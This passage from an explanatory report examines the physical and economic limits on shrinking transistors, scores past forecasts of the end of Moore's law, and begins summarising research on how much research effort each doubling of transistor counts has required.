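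Manufacturers will probably stop shrinking the gate well before it reaches five nanometres. A short gate controls only a thin channel, and electrons move less freely in very thin silicon, so the transistor delivers less current. In imec simulations, silicon sheets 4.5 nanometres thick work down to a gate length of about 12 nanometres (Xi, Gaddemane and colleagues, 2026, *Are gate-all-around 2D CFETs the optimal architecture for the A2 node*). Gates much shorter than 10 nanometres would need sheets thinner than 3 nanometres. This is a growing loss of performance more than a hard limit, since Intel has built transistors with 6-nanometre gates by thinning the silicon to about 2 nanometres.

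Shorter gates would save limited space because the gate is only part of the gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next. SemiWiki's *Standard Cell Scaling* explains that the pitch also includes the width of the metal contact and two insulating spacers. Xi and colleagues assume practical minimums of 10 nanometres for the gate, 16 for the contact and 5 for each spacer, which add up to 36. The pitch on today's most advanced chips is about 48 nanometres. With the same contact and spacers, even a gate of zero length would leave a pitch of 26 nanometres, and narrowing the contact would increase its resistance.

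### Printing finer lines

The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is

CD = k1 × λ / NA.

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines, gives the physical limit of k1 as 0.25. Its most advanced machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. For a standard machine with an NA of 0.33, the resolution limit is 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33, or 10.2 nanometres. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives the resolution as 13 nanometres, so k1 is about 0.32 in practice.

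| Machine | NA | Limit at k1 = 0.25 | Stated resolution | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EUV | 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 13 nm | about $180 million |
| High-NA EUV | 0.55 | 6.1 nm | 8 nm | about $380 million |
| Hyper-NA EUV (proposed) | 0.75 | 4.5 nm | | |

eeNews Europe reported these prices. A resolution of 13 nanometres means lines 13 nanometres wide with equal gaps, or one line every 26 nanometres. The finest wires at the 2 nm node are already 22 nanometres apart from centre to centre, according to *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (alwaysbecurious, 2026). Later nodes on that roadmap need spacings of 12 to 16 nanometres. A 12-nanometre spacing means 6-nanometre lines, slightly finer than even a perfect High-NA machine could print in one exposure.

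Manufacturers can still print such patterns by splitting them between several masks, the stencils that carry the pattern, and exposing the wafer once for each. The formula therefore limits only what a single exposure can print. But each extra mask adds processing steps and another chance of misalignment.

So the choice of machine depends on cost. IBM researchers estimate that one High-NA exposure costs up to 2.5 times as much as a standard one, according to TweakTown's *TSMC could skip High-NA EUV for its next-gen A14 process*. High-NA therefore saves money only where it replaces three or more standard exposures. TechPowerUp reports that where it replaces four, costs fall by a factor of 1.7 to 2.1. Intel has committed to the new machines for volume production. TSMC has decided not to use them for its A14 node (14 ångströms, or 1.4 nanometres). Its chairman said in June 2026 that it had bought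 the equipment for research, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Rejects High-NA EUV Investment Concerns, Confirms Purchase for R&D Use* (2026). ASML's chief executive argued at an imec conference in May 2026 that single exposures will lower costs in the long run, DIGITIMES reports. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument gets stronger as finer lines require more standard exposures.

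A larger aperture also has drawbacks. The depth over which the image stays sharp shrinks with the square of NA, so High-NA has only about a third of the standard depth. According to imec's *High-NA EUVL*, the light-sensitive coating has to be thinner than 20 nanometres, both because of this shallower depth and because lines 8 nanometres wide tend to fall over if they are more than about twice as tall as they are wide. The High-NA optics also shrink the mask's pattern eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold, so a mask of the usual size covers only half as much of the wafer. A full-sized GPU therefore needs two exposures stitched together. In September 2026, ASML and TSMC announced a plan to move the industry from 6-inch to 12-inch masks, which TSMC (2026) expects to remove the need for stitching and lower costs.

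Using light of a much shorter wavelength would mean using x-rays, which knock electrons loose in the material they hit. These electrons scatter and blur the image. Constantin notes that the smallest features anyone had printed with x-rays by 2023 were about 30 nanometres, larger than those printed with EUV.

### Wires, heat and variation

Thinner wires have higher resistance. If engineers shrink a wire to 0.7 of its length, width and height, its resistance rises by a factor of 0.7 / (0.7 × 0.7), or 1.43. Its capacitance falls to 0.7 of its earlier value because capacitance per unit length hardly changes with size. The wire's delay depends on resistance times capacitance, so it stays the same while the transistors get faster. If the wire still has to cross the whole chip, its length stays the same and its delay doubles. Resistance rises further in very thin copper because electrons scatter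 off its surfaces, and imec is looking to ruthenium and molybdenum as replacements.

Wires also use much of a chip's energy. Ho and colleagues give about 150 femtojoules (10^−15 joules) for a 16-bit arithmetic operation and 600 for sending one bit across a chip. They found that the capacitance of wires stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre from 2007 to 2022. Better insulation between wires could cut this by a factor of four at most, since the usual glass has a dielectric constant of about 4 and empty space has 1. Wires therefore take away much of the benefit of shrinking transistors, though they don't stop engineers from doing it.

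Heat also limits the gains from shrinking. Under Dennard scaling, a shrink left the heat per unit of area unchanged. If the voltage stays fixed, the energy of each switching event falls only to 0.7 of its previous value, because only the capacitance shrinks, while the same area holds 2.04 times as many transistors. Heat per unit of area then rises by 43% at the same clock speed. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, most of it in a die of about 8 square centimetres, and at 0.7 volts that takes a current of around 1,000 amperes. Luc Van den hove, the former head of imec, used the term "power wall" for the growing difficulty of both delivering power and removing heat. Better cooling raises the limit but costs more. The target that Xi and colleagues use allows power per unit of area to rise by about 8% a generation, which leaves little room for transistors that are smaller but not more efficient.

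Variation matters more as features get smaller because atoms don't shrink. A gate 10 nanometres long spans about 50 silicon atoms. In FinFETs, the standard transistors of the 2010s, the channel is an upright fin that the factory prints and etches. Victor Moroz of the software company Synopsys told the journalist Lammers that fin widths have a standard deviation of about 0.6 nanometres, or three atoms. Fins narrower than about 3.5 nanometres risk collapsing, so manufacturers must aim for at least 5.5 nanometres to leave a margin.

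Dopants, the impurity atoms that engineers add to silicon to control its conductivity, cause a different kind of variation. At a concentration of 10^19 per cubic centimetre, a cube 10 nanometres on a side contains ten dopant atoms on average. That number varies randomly by about three from one transistor to the next, so each transistor turns on at a slightly different voltage. Engineers largely avoided this by leaving the channels of small transistors undoped, as *A Compact Model of Silicon-Based Nanowire Field Effect Transistor* (2014) describes. Better processes have so far been able to reduce variation, but designers still have to set the supply voltage high enough for the worst transistors on the chip.

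### Why the money may run out first

Shrinking could become too expensive before it reaches any of these limits. In April 2024, TSMC planned to spend $65 billion on three factories in Arizona, or about $22 billion each. If such a factory makes 400,000 wafers a year and has to earn back its cost in five years, each wafer must contribute $11,000, on top of the cost of materials, electricity and staff. If the factory sells only half as many wafers because fewer customers want the newest node, each must contribute $22,000.

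At the prices given in *Defying Moore*, a 3 nm wafer costs 24% more than a 5 nm wafer, but a chip that is half logic and half on-chip memory gains only 22% in density, so its transistors already cost slightly more at 3 nm. Buyers may still want the new node because it is faster or uses less power, and AI companies have been willing to pay for that. Makers of cheaper products have less reason to switch. As they drop out, fewer customers have to cover the cost of the factory, which raises the price and may drive out more of them.

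TSMC already applies this kind of reasoning. It could buy a High-NA machine, which prints finer lines, but it chose the older machine because it was cheaper for the job. TweakTown quotes TSMC's senior vice-president Kevin Zhang as saying that the company tries to add as few masks as possible with each generation to keep costs down.

### More transistors in the same area

Engineers can still raise density by rearranging a chip's parts. Designers build logic from standard cells, which are ready-made blocks of a few transistors placed in rows. On imec's roadmap, as reported by alwaysbecurious, the gate pitch falls from 48 nanometres at the 2 nm node to 39 at A3, while the height of a cell falls from about 132 nanometres to 50. Together these changes make cells 3.25 times as dense, with the smaller pitch contributing a factor of only 1.23 and the shorter cells a factor of 2.64. If imec's dates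 hold, density will double about every seven years.

The first rearrangement, the nanosheet or gate-all-around transistor, is already in mass production. A FinFET's gate wraps around three sides of the fin. In a nanosheet transistor, the channel is a stack of flat sheets and the gate surrounds each one completely, which reduces leakage. The stack also carries more current than a fin in the same footprint. The factory sets the sheets' thickness by growing layers of crystal instead of by printing and etching, and the thickness varies by less than 0.2 nanometres.

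Moving power delivery to the back of the wafer also saves space. On a conventional chip, power comes in from the top and may pass through 15 or more layers of wiring before it reaches the transistors, losing voltage on the way. With power wires on the back, the current has a shorter path and the front has more room for signal wires, so designers can reduce the height of the cells.

The largest gain on the roadmap comes from stacking transistors. Nearly all logic circuits pair n-type transistors, in which electrons carry the current, with p-type transistors, in which gaps left by missing electrons carry it. The two types normally sit side by side with a space between them. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, puts one on top of the other. In principle this doubles density without shrinking any features, but Intel's experiments suggest a 30 to 50% reduction in the area of logic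 circuits, or 1.4 to 2 times the density. The stack still needs room for wires to both levels.

Engineers could then replace the silicon channel with a 2D material, a crystal only a few atoms thick. A single layer of molybdenum disulphide is about 0.7 nanometres thick and still conducts well, unlike silicon that thin. In simulations by Xi and colleagues, transistors with this material worked down to a gate length of about 4 nanometres, compared with 12 for silicon.

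Designers can also stack whole dies. In imec's CMOS 2.0 scheme, only the densest logic uses the newest node, while memory, power management and outside connections go on separate layers made with older, cheaper technology. Older technology works well for on-chip memory, which gains little from a smaller node.

### What the 2026 demonstrations achieved

In June 2026, imec, ASML and TSMC presented n-type and p-type transistors with 2D channels, made on the 300-millimetre wafers that factories use. Silicon Semiconductor's *ASML, TSMC and imec bring industry-ready 2D-material transistors closer* reports a gate pitch of 50 nanometres, a first for such materials, channels as short as 28 nanometres, and 94% of the transistors working. This is an advance on devices that researchers had made one at a time, but the pitch only roughly matches that of today's silicon. The yield also needs to improve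 greatly. If failures are independent, a circuit of 100 transistors would work about once in 500 attempts.

Chuang (2026) reports in *TSMC, ASML, and Imec target 2D chip mass production in Taiwan* that the three partners aim to mass-produce 2D chips within five years. This is hard to reconcile with imec's own roadmap, which introduces 2D channels only around 2041, after the silicon CFET generations. The first products may be simpler, since the partners also want to use 2D materials for transistors among the wiring layers and on the back of the wafer.

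A 2026 study by Xi and colleagues gives reasons to doubt that 2D channels will help main processors soon. At the A2 node (0.2 nanometres), the researchers found that 2D materials and silicon had the same minimum pitch of 36 nanometres, because contacts and spacers take up most of the space. They then simulated circuits using the best contact resistance yet reported for 2D devices. Their basic design ran at less than half the target speed. The best of four designs reached about 90% of the target, but it relied on an idealised contact that factories may be unable to make. The 2D materials performed well, and most of the shortfall came from the contacts and from stray capacitance in the cramped cell.

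IBM announced its alternative to the CFET, the nanostack, in the same month. The company makes transistors on separate wafers, then bonds the wafers together with the two levels staggered like bricks. IBM's *What is a nanostack?* describes a density of about 100 billion transistors on a fingernail-sized chip, nearly twice that of the 2 nm technology IBM showed in 2021, and projects chips that are 50% faster or use 70% less energy. IBM's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* also describes a 40% improvement in on-chip memory, which has barely shrunk elsewhere.

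According to IBM, the more modest experiments behind the announcement showed that the bonding works, that engineers can optimise the two channels separately, and that an inverter, the simplest logic gate, switches as expected. The company hopes for commercial production within five years, according to Peddie's *IBM pushes chips below 1 nm*. It still needs bonding layers that conduct heat better, new inspection methods and design software for stacked circuits. In *IBM's NanoStack Transformational or just another CFET*, TechInsights judges the staggered layout a significant improvement on the CFET, whose aligned transistors should in theory give a smaller cell but don't in practice. Even so, IBM took five years to double the density of its own demonstrations.

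### Stacking costs more and runs hotter

Printing smaller transistors lets a factory make more of them with the same number of steps, while stacking them means repeating many of the steps for each layer. Suppose a wafer costs $10,000, with $6,000 spent on the transistors and $4,000 on the wiring. A shrink that doubles density and raises the wafer's cost to $13,000 would cut the cost of the original number of transistors to $6,500. Stacking a second layer instead would add $6,000, plus perhaps $1,000 for bonding, so the original number would cost $8,500. More layers would spread the wiring cost further, but the figure could never fall below $7,000. This example leaves out the extra wiring that more transistors need and the risk that a flaw in either layer ruins the stack. If 10% of the dies on each layer are faulty, 19% of the two-layer stacks will be faulty.

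Stacking can be cheap in flash memory because manufacturers deposit hundreds of layers and then etch through many of them at once, instead of printing each layer separately. Some CFET designs similarly use shared steps to build both transistors on one wafer. But the gap between channels is only about 5 to 7 nanometres, and the first transistor's gate materials can close it before the second transistor is finished. Xi and colleagues therefore prefer to build the two levels separately, which simplifies the process but can require an additional High-NA mask.

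Two layers of identical transistors also produce twice the heat in the same area, with no extra surface to remove it. If power per unit of area can rise by only 8% while density doubles, each transistor has to use 46% less power. IBM's projected energy saving of 70% would be more than enough. Customers who choose the 50% gain in speed instead would get little or none of that saving, and their chips could produce about twice as much heat per unit of area. Stacking saves some energy by shortening some wires. Heat affects memory most, because stored data fades faster when it is warm, and refreshing the data produces more heat.

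### How far silicon is from the minimum energy

The minimum energy that physics requires for computing is much lower than any limit specific to transistors. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Switching one of today's logic gates takes at least 10^−16 joules, about 35,000 times as much.

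Ho and colleagues estimated how much of that gap silicon chips could close. They assumed that a reliable switch needs between 3 × 10^−20 and 10^−18 joules, since an energy barrier close to Landauer's minimum would let heat flip bits at random. They added the energy of charging the wires, with supply voltages between 0.1 and 0.6 volts, and sampled many combinations of plausible values. Their central estimate is that silicon chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100. This estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five either way, so the gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. They also note that GPU energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years.

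The estimate also matters for price-performance, because buyers pay for electricity as well as chips. Ho and colleagues put the cost of electricity for an H100 at about $3,000 over five years, compared with $30,000 for the chip. Even if the chip were free, buyers would get only eleven times as much computing for their money, and any further gain would have to come from better energy efficiency or cheaper power.

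Even a chip at the estimated limit for silicon would use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules for a 16-bit operation. Based on the lowest transistor count in the study, that operation involves about 480 switching events, and under Landauer's limit, erasing 480 bits takes at least 1.4 × 10^−18 joules. The H100 uses about 500,000 times that minimum. A chip at the silicon limit, with a 200-fold improvement in efficiency, would still use about 2,500 times the minimum.

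Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer erases nothing, because its inputs can always be worked out from its outputs. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) notes that such computations have no known classical minimum energy, provided that the circuits move charge gradually and recover its energy instead of losing it as heat. Ho and colleagues left reversible chips out of their estimate because building them would require a substantial redesign of today's hardware.

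## Expert forecasts of the end and how they turned out

Engineers have predicted the end of Moore's law so often that the predictions have become an industry joke. Cross's 2016 report for The Economist, *Double, double, toil and trouble*, quotes Peter Lee of Microsoft Research as saying that the number of people predicting the law's death doubles every two years. *Moore on Moore* quotes Intel's Mark Bohr as saying, "The end of Moore's Law is always 10 years away."

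Some expert forecasts of the end of Moore's law were badly wrong, several came close, and many are hard to score because the forecasters never made clear which kind of ending they meant.

### Early false alarms

In the early 1980s, many engineers thought that light could not print features much smaller than one micrometre (1,000 nanometres), and that chipmakers would soon need x-rays or electron beams. Chipmakers instead moved to shorter wavelengths of light and better optics, and a standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine now prints lines 13 nanometres wide.

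Twenty years later, *Why Quantum Information Processing*, a 2003 introduction to quantum computing, gave different reasons for expecting an end, one economic and one physical. The economic reason was that the cost of a chip factory doubled with every generation, which would bring it to about $40 billion by 2010, or a tenth of the industry's yearly sales. But in 2016 a leading factory cost only about $7 billion, according to Handel Jones, whose consultancy also produced the disputed figures on cost per transistor. A doubling every four years, the rate given in The Week's *The Great Shrink* (2017), fits better. It would take the cost from $7 billion in 2016 to $28 billion in 2024, and TSMC's planned factories in Arizona came to about $22 billion each.

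The physical reason for the forecast was that each transistor contained fewer and fewer impurity atoms and electrons. Neither can be divided, so extending the trend beyond 2020 made no sense. That was correct, but transistors kept shrinking because engineers learned to leave the channels of small ones undoped, without added impurity atoms.

### How 2025 became the expected date

The prediction that Moore's law would end by about 2025 comes from a few people in a few publications, though articles about computing often attribute it to most forecasters. Nobody seems to have surveyed experts more widely. The claim probably spread through Wikipedia, although a 2024 copy of its *Moore's law* article attributes the prediction only to "some forecasters, including Gordon Moore". A later version adds that they made it between 2012 and 2016. The article cites four works, including Cross's report and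 a feature by the science journalist Mitch Waldrop.

Moore himself gave similar dates between 2005 and 2015. In 2005 he expected chipmakers to reach a fundamental limit in 10 to 20 years, because transistors were approaching the size of atoms. In October 2012, Scientific American's *Moore's Law* reported that even optimists, Moore included, thought there could be trouble in about a decade. In 2015 he told an interviewer that he saw the law "dying here in the next decade or so", this time arguing that every technology eventually saturates. If his first answer meant about 2020, his expected date moved back five years over a decade, much less than Bohr's joke would suggest.

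Other forecasts from those years are harder to judge because they treat node names as real distances. According to The Week, the former Intel designer Bob Colwell thought the industry might reach components "just five nanometres apart" by the early 2020s. Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM told Cross that new transistor designs and materials might keep progress going for five or six more years, to about the same spacing. TSMC began producing its "5 nm" node in 2020, so these were good forecasts of node names, but they were wrong about distances by a factor of ten, since the gates on today's most advanced chips are still about 48 nanometres apart.

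### Forecasts since 2015

Later forecasts are easier to check, because most of them concern a measurable quantity.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | What it concerned | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Brian Krzanich, then head of Intel | Doubling takes 2.5 years, not 2 | Density | Too optimistic: Intel's density took nearly 5 years to double after 2019 |
| 2016 | Linley Gwennap, chip analyst | Already over "from an economic standpoint" | Roughly, cost per transistor | Early: the cost probably kept falling slowly until about 2023 |
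| 2016 | The industry's 2015 roadmap | Shrinking stops around 2021 | Feature size | Nearly right for the distance between gates |
| 2017 | John Hennessy, computer scientist | Doubling takes about 4 years | Density | About right for TSMC from 2018 to 2025 |
| 2020 | Paolo Gargini, roadmap chairman | Lithography reaches its limit around 2029 | Feature size | Open |
| 2020 | Raja Koduri, Intel's chief architect | Another 50-fold gain is possible | Density | 2.4-fold at Intel from 2019 to 2025 |
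| 2022 | Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | Already dead | Cost | Close for cost per transistor, wrong for the price-performance of AI chips |
| 2022 | Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel | Intel will match or beat the law for a decade | Probably density | He gave a slower pace a year later |
| 2023 | Pat Gelsinger | Doubling takes about 3 years | Transistor numbers | Too optimistic for Intel's density, too pessimistic for Nvidia's transistor counts |

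The chip industry's 2015 roadmap was nearly right about when shrinking would stall, but it predicted the replacement much too early. Chipmakers had used a shared forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, to coordinate their research since 1998. In the 2015 edition, which was the last and came out in 2016, they expected that shrinking transistors would stop being economical after about 2021 and that they would build upwards instead. Gates on Intel's 2025 node are about as far apart as they were in 2023. But density kept rising through more compact layouts, and chips with one transistor stacked on another are still not on sale.

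Gargini led the successor to that roadmap. It originally forecast that chipmakers would reach a half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring lines) of 8 nanometres in 2028, but a later edition moves this to 2033 and adds 7 nanometres for 2034. The forecasters attribute the delay partly to cheaper ways of increasing density, such as moving the power wires to the back of the chip. If they are right, the industry could still be short of the limits of lithography in 2029, the year he forecast, simply because it is approaching them more slowly.

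Hennessy's figure was the most accurate of the group. In June 2017 he said that doubling had slowed to every two or three years after 2000 and more recently to about every four (Merritt, 2017, *Moore's Law's End Reboots Industry*). His figure looked too pessimistic for a few years, because the density of Nvidia's chips doubled every 2.3 years between 2017 and 2020, but over the longer period to 2025 the density of TSMC's logic doubled about every four years. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) also gives a doubling time of more than three years.

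David Patterson and Hennessy, who wrote a standard textbook together, gave a lecture in 2018 about a different slowdown. The speed of a single processor core had grown by 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% a year until 2011 and only 7% a year after that. Much of this slowdown came from the end of Dennard scaling, so it is weak evidence about transistor density.

Koduri claimed that a 50-fold gain was possible, so slow progress does not refute him. Such a gain is 5.6 doublings, which would take 11 years at Moore's pace and about 27 at Intel's actual pace since 2019.

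### imec's roadmap to 2038

The most detailed current forecast is the new roadmap imec presented in May 2026. It extends to the A3 or "0.3 nm" node in 2038 and the A2 node around 2041. TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) gives most of the intermediate figures for gate pitch and cell height, which together determine logic density.

| Node | Expected year | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density gain since the row above |
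|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.22× |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 1.93× over three nodes |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 1.38× |

The 3.25-fold total gain over five nodes is about 27% per node, whereas a new node once doubled density. Moore's law would give a 64-fold gain over the same twelve years. The roadmap therefore describes a large slowdown, even though it ends at "0.3 nm" and has a new node every two or three years. Shilov reports in his headline that imec "redefines Moore's Law" by giving more weight to cell size.

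The plan relies more on memory than on logic. alwaysbecurious reports that memory density in the interposer, the layer that connects the dies in a package, should rise from 40 to 300 million bits per square millimetre by the A2 node, a 7.5-fold gain over fifteen years.

imec's dates have also slipped. In a 2025 article, PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap predicts true 10 nm silicon won't arrive until* 2039 gives imec's dates as 2027 for A14, 2029 for A10 and 2031 for A7. A year later A14 and A10 were each about one year further off and A7 about two. Wccftech's *Sub-1nm Process Node Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* reports still later dates, with A7 in 2034 and A3 in 2040. If A3 arrives in 2040, logic density will take about eight years to double, not seven.

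The stacked transistor, or CFET, has been delayed most. Tom's Hardware reported that one earlier roadmap expected it in 2028, and its *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036* gives a date of around 2032. In mid-2026 imec expected it in about 2033. By November imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, was saying that commercial use would have to wait for the A5 node in 2036, according to a Chinese news report, 快科技's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026). No manufacturer has announced a date for mass production. The largest published CFET circuit is a TSMC test device with about 1,000 transistors.

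PC Gamer took the 2025 roadmap as proof that Moore's law was "alive and kicking", but its own example, Intel's desktop processors, fell short of the law's two-year doubling. They went from 1.1 billion transistors in 2011 to just under 18 billion in 2025, doubling about every three and a half years. The article extends this trend to about 300 billion transistors in 2039. The density gains in imec's newer roadmap would supply a factor of only about three, so Intel would need larger chips or more dies for the remaining factor of five.

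### A forecast that its author graded

Few forecasters go back to check their work. One essayist, who argued in late 2021 that reports of the death of Moore's law were premature, published a detailed assessment of that forecast four years later.

The original essay rested on a plot of transistor density over fifty years, which showed density doubling about every 2.5 years with no sign of a slowdown. That pace is plausible. By Cross's figures, Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors on 12 square millimetres in 1971, or about 190 per square millimetre. Blackwell has 130 million per square millimetre, which implies a doubling every 2.7 years. Density has grown more slowly than the number of transistors per chip because chips also got bigger, so any slowdown in density should be judged against a doubling time of about 2.5 years, not two.

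The essayist inferred from the industry's roadmap that density could reach about a billion transistors per square millimetre by around 2028, twenty times that of the GPUs on sale when the essay was written. After that, engineers could stack layers of logic, replace today's main memory with something denser, and build much larger systems. Even if transistors stopped shrinking, buyers had the money and the motive to keep expanding.

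In the later assessment, the essayist conceded that the new data supported those who thought Moore's law was in trouble. Density had fallen below the trend, though not much further than it often had just before a major new node. The clearest miss was SRAM's failure to shrink, and the essayist admitted that they should have recognised in the original essay how serious this would be.

The essayist underestimated ordinary main memory, called DRAM, which kept improving at about a doubling per decade, and overestimated the new types of memory that were supposed to replace it, most of which failed. The essayist concluded that having ten candidate technologies for one problem helps less than it seems, because nearly all new devices fail. But the prediction that money could buy far more computing power was clearly right. The essayist considered the stacking of logic still too speculative to score.

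The billion-transistor figure now looks out of reach for 2028. TSMC's 2 nm node reaches less than a third of it, and imec expects the next node to add only about 22%.

A reader of the original essay made a forecast that is easier to score, a 65% chance that standard AI chips would do ten times as many operations per joule by 2028. The gain after four years was about threefold with number formats held fixed, according to a rough estimate in the assessment. Progress would have to speed up slightly to reach tenfold by 2028.

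### What the forecasters stood to gain

Two statements from September 2022 show how closely forecasts can follow commercial interest. Huang called Moore's law dead while defending a price rise for Nvidia's gaming cards. Several days later, Intel announced a $329 graphics card and replied that the law was not dead. Huang wanted customers to stop expecting cheaper chips, while Intel wanted them to believe that its factories could still produce them.

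Krzanich and Gelsinger both conceded that Moore's law had slowed. Their admissions deserve more trust because they went against the interests of the company both men ran, Intel, which had built its reputation on keeping up with the law. Both also understated the slowdown in Intel's density, as one might expect. Cross notes that Intel had already postponed its 10 nm chips to 2017, but they reached the market in volume only in 2019.

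Roadmaps have a similar bias. They are partly targets, since suppliers use them to decide which machines and materials to have ready, and a research centre like imec needs its partners to believe there is something left to develop. In 2016 the supercomputing researcher Marc Snir told Cross that the industry's roadmap had been too optimistic for a decade. The later delays to the half-pitch and the CFET fit this pattern, so imec's current dates are probably too early as well.

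Forecasts of an "end" are also easier to get right because the word can mean many things. Hackaday's *Exponential Growth in Linear Time* (2015) dates the quiet end of the expectations behind Moore's law to around 2005, roughly when clock speeds stalled. Or-Bach puts the end at the 28 nm node, around 2011, because of cost. Brooks gives the law a fifty-year run, which puts its end near 2015. imec says that the law "in its classic sense" may be near its end but that its spirit of innovation continues, a claim that no measurement of transistors could disprove.

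### Should past false alarms count against new ones?

The 2021 essay gives reasons to doubt new warnings that Moore's law is ending. Around 2000, people were already joking about how often experts had announced the end, and density has since risen about 300-fold. A new warning should therefore need better evidence than the old ones had. According to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014), so many earlier warnings failed partly because engineers found ways around several limits that had seemed fundamental.

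An expert warning of a slowdown is weak evidence if experts give such warnings nearly all the time. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance that density growth is about to slow sharply, and experts warn of a slowdown 95% of the time when one is coming and 90% of the time when it isn't. Hearing a warning then raises the probability only to 21%.

The chip industry has solved many unrelated problems, which shows a general skill and gives some reason to expect it to overcome the current ones. This record is limited evidence, though, because the alarms were about different obstacles, and getting round one doesn't show that anyone can get round another. In the 1980s engineers worried about the wavelength of light, in 2003 about factory costs and stray atoms, and today about the space taken up by contacts and insulating spacers.

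Some of the warnings were correct. Engineers warned that leakage would end Dennard scaling, and it did, within a few years. Progress in DRAM slowed abruptly around 2010, and SRAM has nearly stopped shrinking since TSMC's 5 nm node. The list of false alarms looks impressive partly because people count only warnings about transistor numbers, the one trend that survived.

Markov distinguishes between loose and tight limits. A loose limit is far from anything engineers can build, so it is little use for predicting when progress will end. Landauer's minimum energy is loose, since today's chips use about 500,000 times as much. A tight limit is close to current practice, like the practical minimum of 36 nanometres for the gate pitch. Chips are already at 48 nanometres, and closing that gap would raise density by only a third.

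The strongest reply is that the slowdown can now be measured, so it no longer needs to be forecast. In the example above, suppose that observers would measure a doubling time of four years in 95% of cases with a real slowdown and in 20% of cases without one, since density often dips before a new node. That measurement alone would raise the probability of a slowdown from 20% to 54%. Real observers have more evidence, including separate measurements from TSMC, Intel and Nvidia, and a roadmap in which imec expects logic density to take seven years to double, even though it has every reason to be optimistic.

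## How much research each doubling has needed

Chipmakers kept doubling transistor counts by putting more and more people and money into the work. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated that the number of researchers needed to double the transistors on a chip had grown more than 18-fold since the early 1970s. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, counts the paper among the most influential of its decade on the economics of innovation.

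### Growth as productivity times effort

The paper starts from a simple equation:

growth rate of a technology = research productivity × research effort.

Research effort is the number of people working on the technology, and research productivity is the growth each of them produces. Suppose 1,000 researchers raise the number of transistors on a chip by 35% in a year. Each contributes 0.035%. If the same growth later takes 18,000 researchers, each contributes about 0.002%, so research productivity has fallen 18-fold.

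The equation is true by definition, because productivity is defined as growth divided by effort. The economists wanted to test whether productivity stays constant, as many models of economic growth assume. If it does, a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing at the same percentage rate forever, and 18 times as many would make it grow 18 times as fast.

Economists already knew that research productivity appeared to fall for the US economy as a whole. Defenders of models that assume constant research productivity replied that researchers might be spreading out over more products, with no decline in productivity for any one product. Measuring research productivity for a single technology, such as the computer chip, can test this explanation.

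In the 2017 working-paper version of their study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured growth by the number of transistors on a processor. They treated this number as doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014, and gave the growth rate as a steady 35% a year. The earlier figure of 41% describes the same pace, but compares one year's total with the next. Economists usually treat growth as continuous, which gives ln 2 / 2, or 35%. The paper's other percentages follow the same convention.

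The paper assumes a perfectly steady pace, which is a reasonable simplification, since the full record from 1971 to 2021 averages one doubling every 2.03 years. If the pace slowed towards the end, research productivity fell further than the paper estimates. A bigger problem is that the paper calls its measure chip density, although it is the number of transistors per chip.

### Turning company accounts into researchers

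No one has a headcount of everybody who has worked on smaller transistors since 1971. Bloom and colleagues estimated it by dividing research spending by a wage:

R = research spending / wage of a skilled worker.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing research spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, which stands in for a researcher's wage. A company that spends $10 million when a researcher costs $50,000 has an effort of 200 researchers, and so does one that spends $30 million when a researcher costs $150,000. Spending includes equipment and materials, which are counted as the number of researchers the same money could have hired.

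Research spending was adjusted for wages instead of consumer prices for two reasons. First, wages rise as the economy becomes more productive, so a laboratory has to spend more every year just to keep the same staff, and adjusting only for consumer prices would count part of that increase as extra research. Second, adjusting for wages roughly accounts for talent. If companies hire the best people first and pay later recruits less, each later recruit adds less to the research total.

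The spending figures come from the accounts of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of manufacturing equipment around the world. The chipmakers include Intel, Motorola, Texas Instruments and Samsung, as well as firms that have since declined, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Leaving out the firms that declined would have made early effort look too small and its growth too large. Intel, the obvious company to study, accounted for only 0.4% of the spending in 1971.

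Much of these companies' research is unrelated to transistors, so the economists looked at the share of each firm's US patents in the semiconductor category. Intel's share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. Their "narrow" measure multiplies every firm's research spending by its patent share. Their "broad" measure counts all research spending by specialist chip firms and applies the patent share only to conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba. Some versions also halve the research spending of conglomerates and of newer firms that concentrate on memory or on chips for televisions and cars.

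### An 18-fold rise in effort

In the main estimate, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the number of transistors per chip kept growing by 35% a year. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or by 6.8% a year. At that rate it halves about every ten years (ln 2 / 0.068), so the industry had to double its research effort about every decade to keep Moore's law on schedule.

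Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation with other ways of counting research:

| Research counted | Fall in productivity, 1971–2014 | Fall per year | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
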